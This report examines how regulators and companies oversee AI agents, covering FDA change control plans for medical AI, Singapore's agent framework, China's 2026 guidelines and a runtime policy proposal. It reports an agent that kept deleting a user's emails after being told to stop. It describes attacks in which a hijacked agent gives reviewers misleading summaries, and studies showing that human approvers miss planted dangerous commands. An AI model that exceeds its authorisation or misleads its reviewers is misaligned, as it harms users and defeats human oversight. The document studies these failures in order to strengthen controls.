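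Guda and colleagues met similar problems when they built agents to verify customers' identities for a consumer credit product. An outdated policy in the document store made the agents demand unnecessary checks. The system kept logs of tool calls, but nobody could match them to individual cases. Internal audit or observation of the running system revealed these problems, while testing with simulated attacks did not. Guda and colleagues concluded that the main unit of evidence should be the messages between agents, more than the calls to the language model. They describe a single deployment, which handled identity checks rather than loan decisions, but the same gaps would make it hard to explain why a loan was refused.

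If the records leave doubt about which factor was decisive, the bank can rerun the application. If the agents refuse the loan in all 20 runs with the old policy and approve it in 19 of 20 with the new one, the policy almost certainly decided the case. A rerun can only supplement the original records, though, because the legal question is which factors the lender actually considered, not which would matter in a repeat.

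A simpler arrangement is to let agents gather the documents and have ordinary software calculate the ratio and apply the limit. The reason for a refusal would then follow from the figures. But the software would not check whether the applicant's income was $4,000 or $4,800, so the bank would still need a record of how the agent arrived at the number.

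## The US Food and Drug Administration: approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device often has to ask a regulator before changing it, whereas a US bank can usually update its credit model without asking first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

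This works better for a hip implant than for software that improves with data. Suppose a company trains a program on 20,000 X-rays and gets it authorised. A year later the company has 60,000 X-rays and a better version, but hospitals have to keep using the old one while the company prepares a second application and the FDA reviews it. Letting companies update freely would be risky, because a retrained model can get worse at some things while improving at others.

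The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, along with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress put it into law in 2022. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act allows something similar. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It was issued in August 2025 and followed a December 2024 edition with the same title.

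Plans are optional, as FDA officials stressed in a webinar in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 but does not say how many have a plan.

### What a plan contains

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the three parts of a plan under the current edition. The first part, a description of modifications, lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and how often. It also states whether software will make them automatically or a person has to act, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of changes, each of them testable.

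The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change, including how it will collect new data, retrain the system, test its performance and release the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The protocol also sets the acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve. Under the 2024 edition, if a version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker must record the failure and must not release the version.

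The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each planned change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect if the manufacturer makes them all. This is a good reason to keep the list of changes short, since a plan with five optional changes allows 32 possible versions of the device.

A plan can cover retraining the device on new data to improve its performance, and taking the same input from new sources, such as another make of scanner. It can also cover improvements for a particular group of patients the device already serves. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

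### What still needs a new application

Before releasing an update, the maker has to answer two questions. Does the plan list this change? And did the maker follow the protocol's methods and meet its criteria? If the answer to both is yes, the maker documents the change in its own records and goes ahead. Otherwise it will probably need a new application. FDA guidance illustrates the difference with invented devices, including these four:

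| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a listed standard | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or directly by patients |
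| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Retraining to find more of them | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan listed the change, but the maker had to establish the correct answers by another method, so the FDA had never reviewed the test that the new version passed. In the feeding tube example, the software is just as accurate at detecting collapsed lungs, but it still needs a new application because the plan did not include that use.

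The guidance is non-binding, but a maker with an authorised plan must follow that plan. Departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could then seek an injunction or have the device seized.

Users also need to know about updates, because a radiologist who has learned when to distrust the old version may trust the new one when it is wrong. The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, the supporting data, the device's current performance and how the maker will inform users. It should leave out changes the maker has planned but not yet made.

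### Two updates to a fracture detector

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays for a radiologist to check. Its plan allows it to retrain the model once a year. Each new version must be tested on 500 X-rays that show a fracture, and the company may release it only if the lower 95% bound on its sensitivity is at least 90%. Sensitivity is the share of fractures the software finds. The bound allows for luck in the choice of test images. If *p* is the share found in the test, the plan calculates the bound as:

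lower bound = *p* − 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/500]

In the first year, the new version finds 470 of the 500 fractures, or 94%. The lower bound is 0.94 − 0.021, or about 91.9%, so the company releases it. In the second year, the new version finds 460, or 92%. The lower bound is 0.92 − 0.024, or about 89.6%, so the company has to keep the old version. A new version must find at least 462 of the 500 fractures to be released.

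The second version may well be good enough. If its true sensitivity is 92%, it would still fail this test more than half the time. The company will be tempted to look for a reason to release it, and it would not have to look far:

- **The formula.** A "lower 95% bound" can also mean a one-sided bound, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. With that formula, 460 fractures give a bound just above 90.0%, and the version passes.
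- **The images.** If the company decides that two of the missed X-rays were too blurry to count, the version has found 460 out of 498, and it passes by the original formula.
- **The number of attempts.** A version that finds exactly 90% of fractures, with no margin at all, has about a 4% chance of passing. If the company trained ten such versions and tested each on new images, at least one would pass about a third of the time.

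Each of these choices could be defended if the company had made it before the test, but making them afterwards lets the company release almost any version that comes close. The FDA therefore asks makers to specify the statistics, the sample size and the grounds for excluding images in advance, in the protocol. It also asks how they will prevent bias if they reuse test images, since developers can gradually learn which images the software gets wrong. A company worried about rejecting good versions can plan a larger test. Finding 920 out of 1,000 would pass, with a lower bound of about 90.3%, but the company has to commit to the sample of 1,000 before it sees the result for the first 500.

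The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because software that marked every X-ray as fractured would find all 500 fractures. A passing total can hide poor results for one group of patients. If 50 of the 500 X-rays are of children, the software could find only 40 of the children's fractures and 430 of the adults', and still pass with 470.

Small losses can also accumulate over several updates. If each version only had to be within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 94% to 84%. The fixed minimum of 90% prevents a drop that large, and the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent one. These measures largely address Schnurr's concern that many small updates could together amount to a substantial modification.

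### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

The fracture detector gives the same kind of answer every time, but generative AI, which includes the language models that run most agents, produces text or images that may differ with each use. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in 2024 to discuss generative devices and in 2025 to discuss digital devices for mental health. At the second meeting, experts worried about people seeking support from unregulated chatbots, some of which falsely claim to be therapists.

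In March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's generative application for patients. The designation gives a maker closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but not permission to sell the device. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports another designation that month, for a program that interprets chest X-rays and writes a report. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced one more in late November, for software that drafts radiology reports.

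It is less clear whether any generative device has completed the whole process. In September a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but no generative ones. But Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points to UpDoc, a prescription program that helps adults manage their insulin. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, and its maker announced the following June that it uses language models that talk to patients. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) attributes to the maker the claim that UpDoc is the first such device.

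The two accounts may be compatible. According to the advisory firm IntuitionLabs, the FDA's summary describes UpDoc as having two parts. A conversation service records the patient's blood sugar, meals and symptoms, and a separate service carries out a physician's dosing instructions. The FDA may not count a device as generative if the language model only collects information and other software determines the dose. So a language model seems to be talking to patients as part of a cleared device, even though the FDA says it has authorised no generative devices.

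A device "built on a foundation model", a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, is not necessarily generative. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes one that the FDA cleared in September, which marks suspected abnormalities on X-rays.

### Changes to an agent that its maker can list

This invented example borrows UpDoc's division of labour. A company makes an agent that phones adults with diabetes every morning. The agent asks about their blood sugar and symptoms, tells them the dose that separate software has calculated from their doctor's instructions, and passes worrying reports to a nurse.

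A change control plan would suit a new version of the language model fairly well. The company could prepare 500 test calls in which a simulated patient mentions a sign of dangerously low blood sugar, and require the new version to alert the nurse. The standard would have to be much higher than for the fracture detector, because a radiologist also looks at the X-ray, while there may be nobody else listening to the call. To show with the same confidence that the new version catches at least 99% of such calls, the company could not accept a single miss in the 500. This takes an exact calculation, because the formula above is unreliable near 100%. The protocol would also need marking criteria, since two nurses may disagree about whether "a bit shaky" called for an alert.

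New tools are more varied. A tool that reads blood sugar from another brand of sensor resembles the extra smartphones in the FDA's example, so the plan could list the standard a sensor must meet. A tool that lets the agent order prescriptions would probably need a new application, because it would give the agent a new kind of power over the patient's treatment.

A plan also assumes that the device maker decides when to update, but the supplier of a rented language model may replace it first. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is not a statement of policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the FDA included a separate question about updates to another company's foundation model. The FDA's paper also suggests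 that suppliers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files about their models. These files would help reviewers understand what is inside a device, but they would not stop an unannounced update. To prevent one, the device maker needs a contract that lets it stay on the tested version until the next version has passed testing.

### Behaviour that arises during use

Suppose the agent keeps notes on its calls and drifts much as the recruitment agent did. It records that some patients are annoyed when a nurse phones them about a minor complaint, and six months later it alerts the nurse less often.

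The plan could not have listed this change because nobody foresaw it. A test would also come too late, since patients encounter the changed agent before the change can be detected, whereas a new version of the fracture detector has to pass its test before it reaches any patients. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the FDA's quality rules. Under these rules, a design change triggers fresh verification after release, but a generative device may get worse without any design change.

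One solution is to replace gradual drift with periodic updates. The company could let the agent remember facts about each patient immediately, such as a new phone number, but hold back general lessons about how to conduct calls. Once a quarter, it would add those lessons to a copy of the agent, run the 500 test calls and release the copy only if it passed. The agent would learn more slowly, and the company would have to separate facts from lessons reliably, which can be hard. For example, "Mrs Ortiz dislikes calls from the nurse" is a fact about one patient, but it could still change how the agent handles her symptoms.

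Another possibility is for the plan to cover a range of permitted behaviour instead of a list of changes. The FDA's guidance contains the beginnings of this idea. For devices that update automatically, the FDA suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of updates. A plan for the diabetes agent might include two kinds of limit:

- **Limits that software enforces.** The agent can't alter a dose, and certain phrases from a patient always alert the nurse, whatever the agent decides.
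- **Limits on measured rates.** In a monthly test, the agent must alert the nurse in at least 99% of calls that require it. If it falls short, the company restores an earlier version.

The first kind of limit holds no matter how the agent's behaviour drifts, but it covers only actions or phrases that someone can specify. The agent could follow every such limit and still persuade a patient that her blurred vision is nothing to worry about. The second kind can detect that, but only if the test includes similar conversations and only after the behaviour has begun.

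The current rules probably do not allow a plan that relies on such a range alone. The FDA wants each planned change to be specific and testable, and "anything the agent may learn within these limits" is neither. The FDA would also have to judge whether the whole range was safe. The discussion paper acknowledges that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, as MedTech Dive reports. As an alternative, the FDA is considering a competence assessment modelled on doctors' exams, supervised work and periodic re-evaluation. A device would first be tested on its knowledge and safety using standard tests, and then with real or simulated patients. This is more realistic than listing every behaviour, but while a doctor who passes a hard exam can usually be trusted with easier questions, that is less safe to assume of a language model.

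The discussion paper includes a category of questions on agentic systems. Its risk scale runs from software that only informs, through software that acts under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. On this scale, the diabetes agent would face closer scrutiny if it chose doses itself. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that risk also depends on the consequences of a wrong output. After release, a maker might have to repeat the original tests regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. The law firm Katten (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the maker's own model.

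The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for this monitoring. Lenz, who advises device makers, says the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments on the FDA's approach.

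Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, the FDA already lets some companies sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect evidence from real use. One of these companies, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. According to Innolitics, the data will support a later application for authorisation.

Monitoring of this kind can limit the harm from drift, but some patients will be affected before anyone detects it. Suppose patients mention a sign of dangerously low blood sugar in 200 of the diabetes agent's 10,000 monthly calls. If the agent goes from missing 1% of these cases to missing 5%, then until the next test reveals the change, about eight more patients a month will go without a call from the nurse.

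## Singapore and China: setting an agent's limits before it starts

Singapore's framework for agents focuses more on the stage before monitoring, when an organisation decides what the agent can access and which decisions it may make alone. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies called for similar limits. Both countries expect people to approve an agent's riskier actions, but recent studies show that people often approve actions they should stop.

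Singapore's digital ministry presented its framework for AI agents as guidance when it announced the first version in January 2026, so no company has to follow it (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

### What an agent can reach and how much it decides

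IMDA's distinction between action-space and autonomy separates two decisions that a company might otherwise make together. Suppose a hotel in Singapore wants an agent to reorder towels, soap and cleaning supplies. The agent's action-space depends on its tools. It might only read stock levels, or it might also enter orders in the hotel's purchasing system, or pay outside suppliers. Its autonomy depends on how closely its instructions prescribe the steps and on how much a manager is involved. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement, which at the hotel might look like this:

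1. The manager approves every action.
2. The manager approves significant steps, such as placing an order, and can take over at any time.
3. The manager approves only critical steps, such as an order above $2,000, and deals with failures.
4. The agent asks nobody, though the manager may check its records later.

The scale draws on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability. The hotel could therefore use the most capable model and still make it ask before every order. The two limits also address different risks. An agent that can only read stock levels needs little supervision, however freely it decides where to look. But if an agent that can pay any supplier misreads 40 boxes of soap as 4,000, it could do a lot of damage even while following a fixed procedure.

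IMDA suggests that companies decide how much freedom to give an agent by rating how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on how much error the task tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood rises with autonomy, with the complexity of the task and of the whole system, and with reliance on an outside supplier whose agent the company cannot inspect. Access to outside systems affects both severity and likelihood, since an agent can leak data to them and attackers can use them to send it instructions. The framework gives no weights or cut-off scores, so two hotels could rate the same purchasing agent differently. IMDA also notes that ordinary software with fixed steps would do some of these jobs better.

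### Access controls and written instructions

A company can tell an agent not to do something or make it unable to do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An email tool without a delete function would have prevented the deletions.

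IMDA also prefers this second kind of control for procedures. If steps must happen in a fixed order, the company should build that order into the software. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, where another model may be the better filter.

In one of the framework's company cases, Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, sets strict limits on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total for the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and account numbers, so a manipulative message cannot extract that data from it. The agent could presumably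 still accept a false expense claim that falls within the limits.

### Whose action was it?

If Mei Ling, the hotel's purchasing manager, let the agent use her own login, an auditor could not tell her orders from the agent's. IMDA therefore advises giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linked to the person, department or supervising agent accountable for it. The records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a named user. A central register should list all agents and their permissions, so the organisation can withdraw those it no longer needs.

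Permissions should follow least privilege, expire with the task or session, and not be transferable to another agent. Users should also not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so that a trainee can't use the hotel's agent to read contracts that only Mei Ling may open.

This rule is harder to apply when several people share one agent, because the agent needs different permissions depending on who is asking. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test an internal agent for this problem. Using seven accounts across four areas of the business, the testers tried to extract forbidden information through indirect questions. For example, they used an account limited to property to ask about a hotel's revenue. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly for shared agents and for agents that create other agents.

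China is working on agent identities that would be valid beyond a single company. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports on a unified identity system for agents, introduced in June. The Chinese government document of May also proposes exploring registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and certifications. A shared registry would help a soap supplier that receives an order from an agent it has never dealt with, whereas the hotel's own register helps the hotel's auditor.

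### Gradual release and later changes

IMDA advises releasing agents in stages, beginning with trained users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, followed this approach with coding agents. In October 2025 it released two to its own employees only, for use on non-critical systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tool servers. During this stage it built central logging and a list of approved servers. It is now extending access to developers in other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

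The staging limited the damage an early failure could do. But GovTech's account does not mention any result that would have delayed the second stage, whereas the maker of a medical device with a change control plan must name its acceptance criteria in advance. The pharmaceutical company MSD comes closer to setting such a condition. It sorts agents into five levels and will allow the highest levels only once software at its AI gateway enforces its policies while the agents run.

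IMDA wants a fresh review when an agent gets a new model or tool, and also when the business, the law or the agent's performance changes. Drift would count as a change in performance, but it would trigger a review only if someone noticed it. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refining the agent's written instructions, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. This may underestimate the effect of changing the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that rephrasing alone can make agents do worse, so even a light review should include repeating the main tests.

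### Two ways to place approval checkpoints

IMDA recommends approval checkpoints before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Users can add their own, such as a spending limit. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. Two companies in the framework apply this advice differently.

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests, or tickets. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers. The table applies the tiers to 1,000 tickets, assuming an approval takes an engineer five minutes.

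| Tickets | Examples | What the agent may do | Time spent on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (60%) | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, subject to audits every two weeks | None |
| 300 (30%) | Failed connections between systems, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve | 25 hours |
| 100 (10%) | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | None, as people do the work |

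Approving all 1,000 tickets would take engineers about 83 hours. The tiers let them concentrate on the 300 where their judgement is most useful.

The actions in the top row are less safe than they look. Dayos treats them as fully reversible, and an engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may copy confidential files long before the next audit, and nobody can undo that. The audit also covers only some of the tickets. If the agent mishandled six of the 600 and the auditor checked 50 at random, the auditor would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

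The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. A request for "access" may be a change to somebody's permissions, which belongs in the bottom tier. That tier is therefore a firm limit only if the agent's own permissions block such changes however it classifies the ticket. Dayos does not say whether they do.

The Chinese technology company Tencent sets its approval checkpoints by type of action. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs it to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to fetch something from the internet or to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. Approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and asks again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

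Sorting by action is easier for software to enforce, because a program can recognise an attempt to edit a file more reliably than it can recognise a risky ticket. But an engineer who approves one command may not know its purpose, whereas a Dayos engineer sees a diagnosis and a proposed solution. It also seems odd that approval lasts longer for shell commands than for edits, since a shell command can do far more. Approving actions one at a time also doesn't show the engineer what several permitted actions can do together.

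The plain-language explanations help only if they are accurate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them out with requests. If CodeBuddy writes its own explanations, an attacker who has taken over the agent could have it describe a harmful command as a routine backup.

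The companies are describing their own systems, and Dayos and Tencent sell the products they describe. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing software saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't report how often the agent gets a ticket wrong. Neither company says how often its engineers reject a request.

### Whether reviewers notice a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in the past. The bias may grow stronger as the agent gets better, because an engineer who has approved 200 good fixes has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. IMDA suggests two warning signs, a low override rate (the share of requests that reviewers reject or change) and a short response time.

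A low override rate is ambiguous. Leaving aside good requests that reviewers reject by mistake:

override rate = share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests that reviewers catch

Suppose the Dayos engineers reject six of their 300 requests, an override rate of 2%. The rate would be the same whether the agent made six bad proposals and the engineers caught them all, or it made 60 and they missed 54. A rising rate is equally hard to interpret, since it could mean a worse agent or more careful engineers.

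Response times have a similar weakness. An experienced engineer may recognise a familiar fix in 20 seconds, while a careless one may leave the request open while away at lunch. A response time that never varies is probably more revealing, because a reviewer who spends eight seconds on both a spelling correction and a database change is unlikely to be reading either.

Planting a small number of bad requests, with the requested actions disabled, would be enough to measure the catch rate directly. If ten were planted, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests would catch at least seven about 99% of the time, while one who catches 14% would almost never catch that many.

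Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

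In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like any low override rate, this figure is ambiguous. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but people may also be approving requests without checking them carefully. The experiment makes this second explanation more likely. Many users have also stopped looking at individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some time used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

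Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, an automated check that replaces the requests, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, who might have been more careful. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were low throughout the session.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Another 110 got past both the check and the tester. Since August, auto mode has been the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Auto mode is not an approval checkpoint, because no person makes the decision. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

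Other studies also find weak review, for different reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fell into both groups. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often a reviewer prevented one.

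Yan had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. About a third of them let the assistant read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The 60% block rate is much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. Yan's participants reviewed 18 requests in everyday language, while Anthropic's testers reviewed long runs of technical commands. Some of Yan's participants may also have welcomed the extra help, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved.

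### Fewer requests that say more

The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which shows that people will say no when they have something to judge. They may just have strong opinions about how to build software, so a rejection doesn't show that they spotted a danger. On this evidence, having an engineer consider a diagnosis and a proposed fix, as in the middle tier at Dayos, is a better checkpoint than having someone approve a stream of individual commands. The agent may not follow an approved plan, so access controls still have to cover the individual steps.

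GovTech reached a similar conclusion from experience. To reduce the burden on its approvers, it let developers run coding agents in an isolated environment, where the agents can execute some commands without approval. This replaces an approval with a limit on permissions, which doesn't depend on a tired approver's attention.

Permanent approvals also reduce the number of requests, but with weaker justification. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person may have approved the same thing ten times out of fatigue. Refusals are also ambiguous, since a developer who refuses a command may be rejecting only that command or the whole approach. An agent that assumes only the command was rejected may try to reach the same result another way.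 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests addressing fatigue directly by tracking how a reviewer's acceptance rate changes as they tire and rotating people between tasks.

These findings expose a weakness in Singapore's framework. Where a technical limit is unreliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review to catch what gets through. Reviewers therefore matter most where the other controls are weakest, but a tired reviewer may catch very little. The checkpoints depend on the regular audits of reviewers that IMDA advises, and those audits need more than override rates and response times.

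### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. Item 6, in the translation published with Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

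- decisions reserved exclusively for the user;
- decisions that need the user's authorisation;
- decisions the agent may make autonomously.

Users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

If a woman in Chengdu asks an assistant on her phone to arrange a weekend in Xi'an, its maker might let it compare timetables autonomously, require her authorisation to buy a train ticket, and leave the decision to sign a travel insurance contract to her alone. Item 6 does not specify which actions belong to each of the three kinds, so somebody else has to decide.

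It also doesn't say whether the user must authorise each action. If she can tell the assistant to buy any ticket under 500 yuan, its later purchases are autonomous in practice, although they fall within her authorisation.

The most demanding part of item 6 is giving the user the final say over autonomous actions. If an agent acts before the user knows, she can have the final say only by undoing the action. That works for a calendar entry but not for a non-refundable ticket or a message to her employer. Read strictly, item 6 therefore bars agents from taking irreversible actions autonomously. This would bring it close to Singapore's advice to require approval for such actions.

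Yan's study tests a similar three-way division. Before the simulated day began, another 35 participants set standing rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. For each category, they told the assistant to act freely, to ask, or never to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. When the assistant asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among participants who set no rules and had to approve everything. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of such actions.

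Yan compared complete designs, so the results don't show why the rule-setters approved more. The simulation involved no real money, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later instead of assigning them at random. Still, the pattern suggests a risk in applying item 6. If makers let users do the sorting, most decisions may fall into the middle category, where protection depends on how carefully people read requests. A maker that put the most dangerous actions off limits from the start would protect users who never look at their settings.

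### Whether the Chinese document binds companies

English-language accounts give different impressions of the document's legal force. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines". Geopolitechs' commentary says sensitive sectors will face filing requirements, testing and product recalls, which sounds more like binding law.

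The official text supports a position between the two. Its opening, which Sinocism gives in Chinese and English, says the three bodies wrote the Opinions to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy of spreading AI through the economy. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes them in the same way. In most of the security and governance provisions, the three bodies ask officials and industry to study, explore, encourage or improve something. These provisions set no fines for companies and no deadlines.

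Item 11 of the Opinions directs regulators to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and to apply filing, testing and recalls in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards. A company's duty to file would therefore come from those existing rules. The Opinions direct the authorities and do not by themselves oblige a company to sort its agent's decisions into three kinds.

A company that wants to sell an agent to Chinese hospitals would still be unwise to ignore the Opinions, since one of the bodies that wrote them will help decide whether to permit the product. Some of their content may also become binding later. The Opinions support mandatory standards for health care, transport, media and public security, and China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster progress on AI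 legislation.

### What each country leaves to companies

The University of Hong Kong's note *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one, and the contrast holds for sensitive sectors. Singapore's framework lets each organisation, whatever its sector, rate its own risks, choose its own tiers and decide where human approval is required. In China, regulators decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors before a company makes any of those choices.

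The contrast is weaker for everyday uses. For entertainment and office work, China's item 11 relies on self-assessment, reporting, the rules of online platforms and self-regulation by industry. Several industry agreements have followed:

- In July, internet companies signed a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).
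- In August, the payment industry's association issued a convention on payments made by agents, as Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026) reports.
- In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a general convention on developing agents, described in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

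The state is involved even here, since a research institute under the industry ministry led the November convention. The convention commits its members to both stronger security and faster deployment in manufacturing and commerce, and the government shares these two aims. The government's AI+ policy sets a target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for agents and similar products, so the authorities that supervise agents are also under pressure to promote their use. Singapore likewise presents its framework as a way to help companies adopt agents with confidence, but without such a target.

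For an ordinary office agent, a company in either country mostly assesses itself. The two countries differ much more on an agent that decides which patients a doctor should see first. A hospital using Singapore's framework would begin with its own risk assessment, while a Chinese hospital would first have to find out whether regulators allow that use.

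## A proposal to judge each action by the steps before it

Permissions that an organisation sets before an agent starts cannot depend on what the agent does later. Suppose a boiler repair company in Leeds has an agent that orders spare parts. The agent is allowed to read customer records, because it needs to know which boilers have broken down, and to email outside companies, because it buys parts from them. The company forbids emailing customer data to outsiders. If the agent reads a customer's address and door code and includes them in an emailed order, it breaks this rule, even though it had permission both to read the records and to send the email. Removing either permission would prevent this, but would also stop the agent from doing its job.

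*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes checking each action, just before it runs, against the steps that led up to it. The paper appeared in March and sets out a design without experimental results. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which is developing software of this kind. Other groups have built and measured similar systems, so parts of the idea can be tested.

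### What a policy is

In the proposal, a policy is a function with four inputs that returns a number between 0 and 1:

*π*ⱼ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

The *j* identifies one of the organisation's policies. The inputs are:

- ***A***, the agent, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
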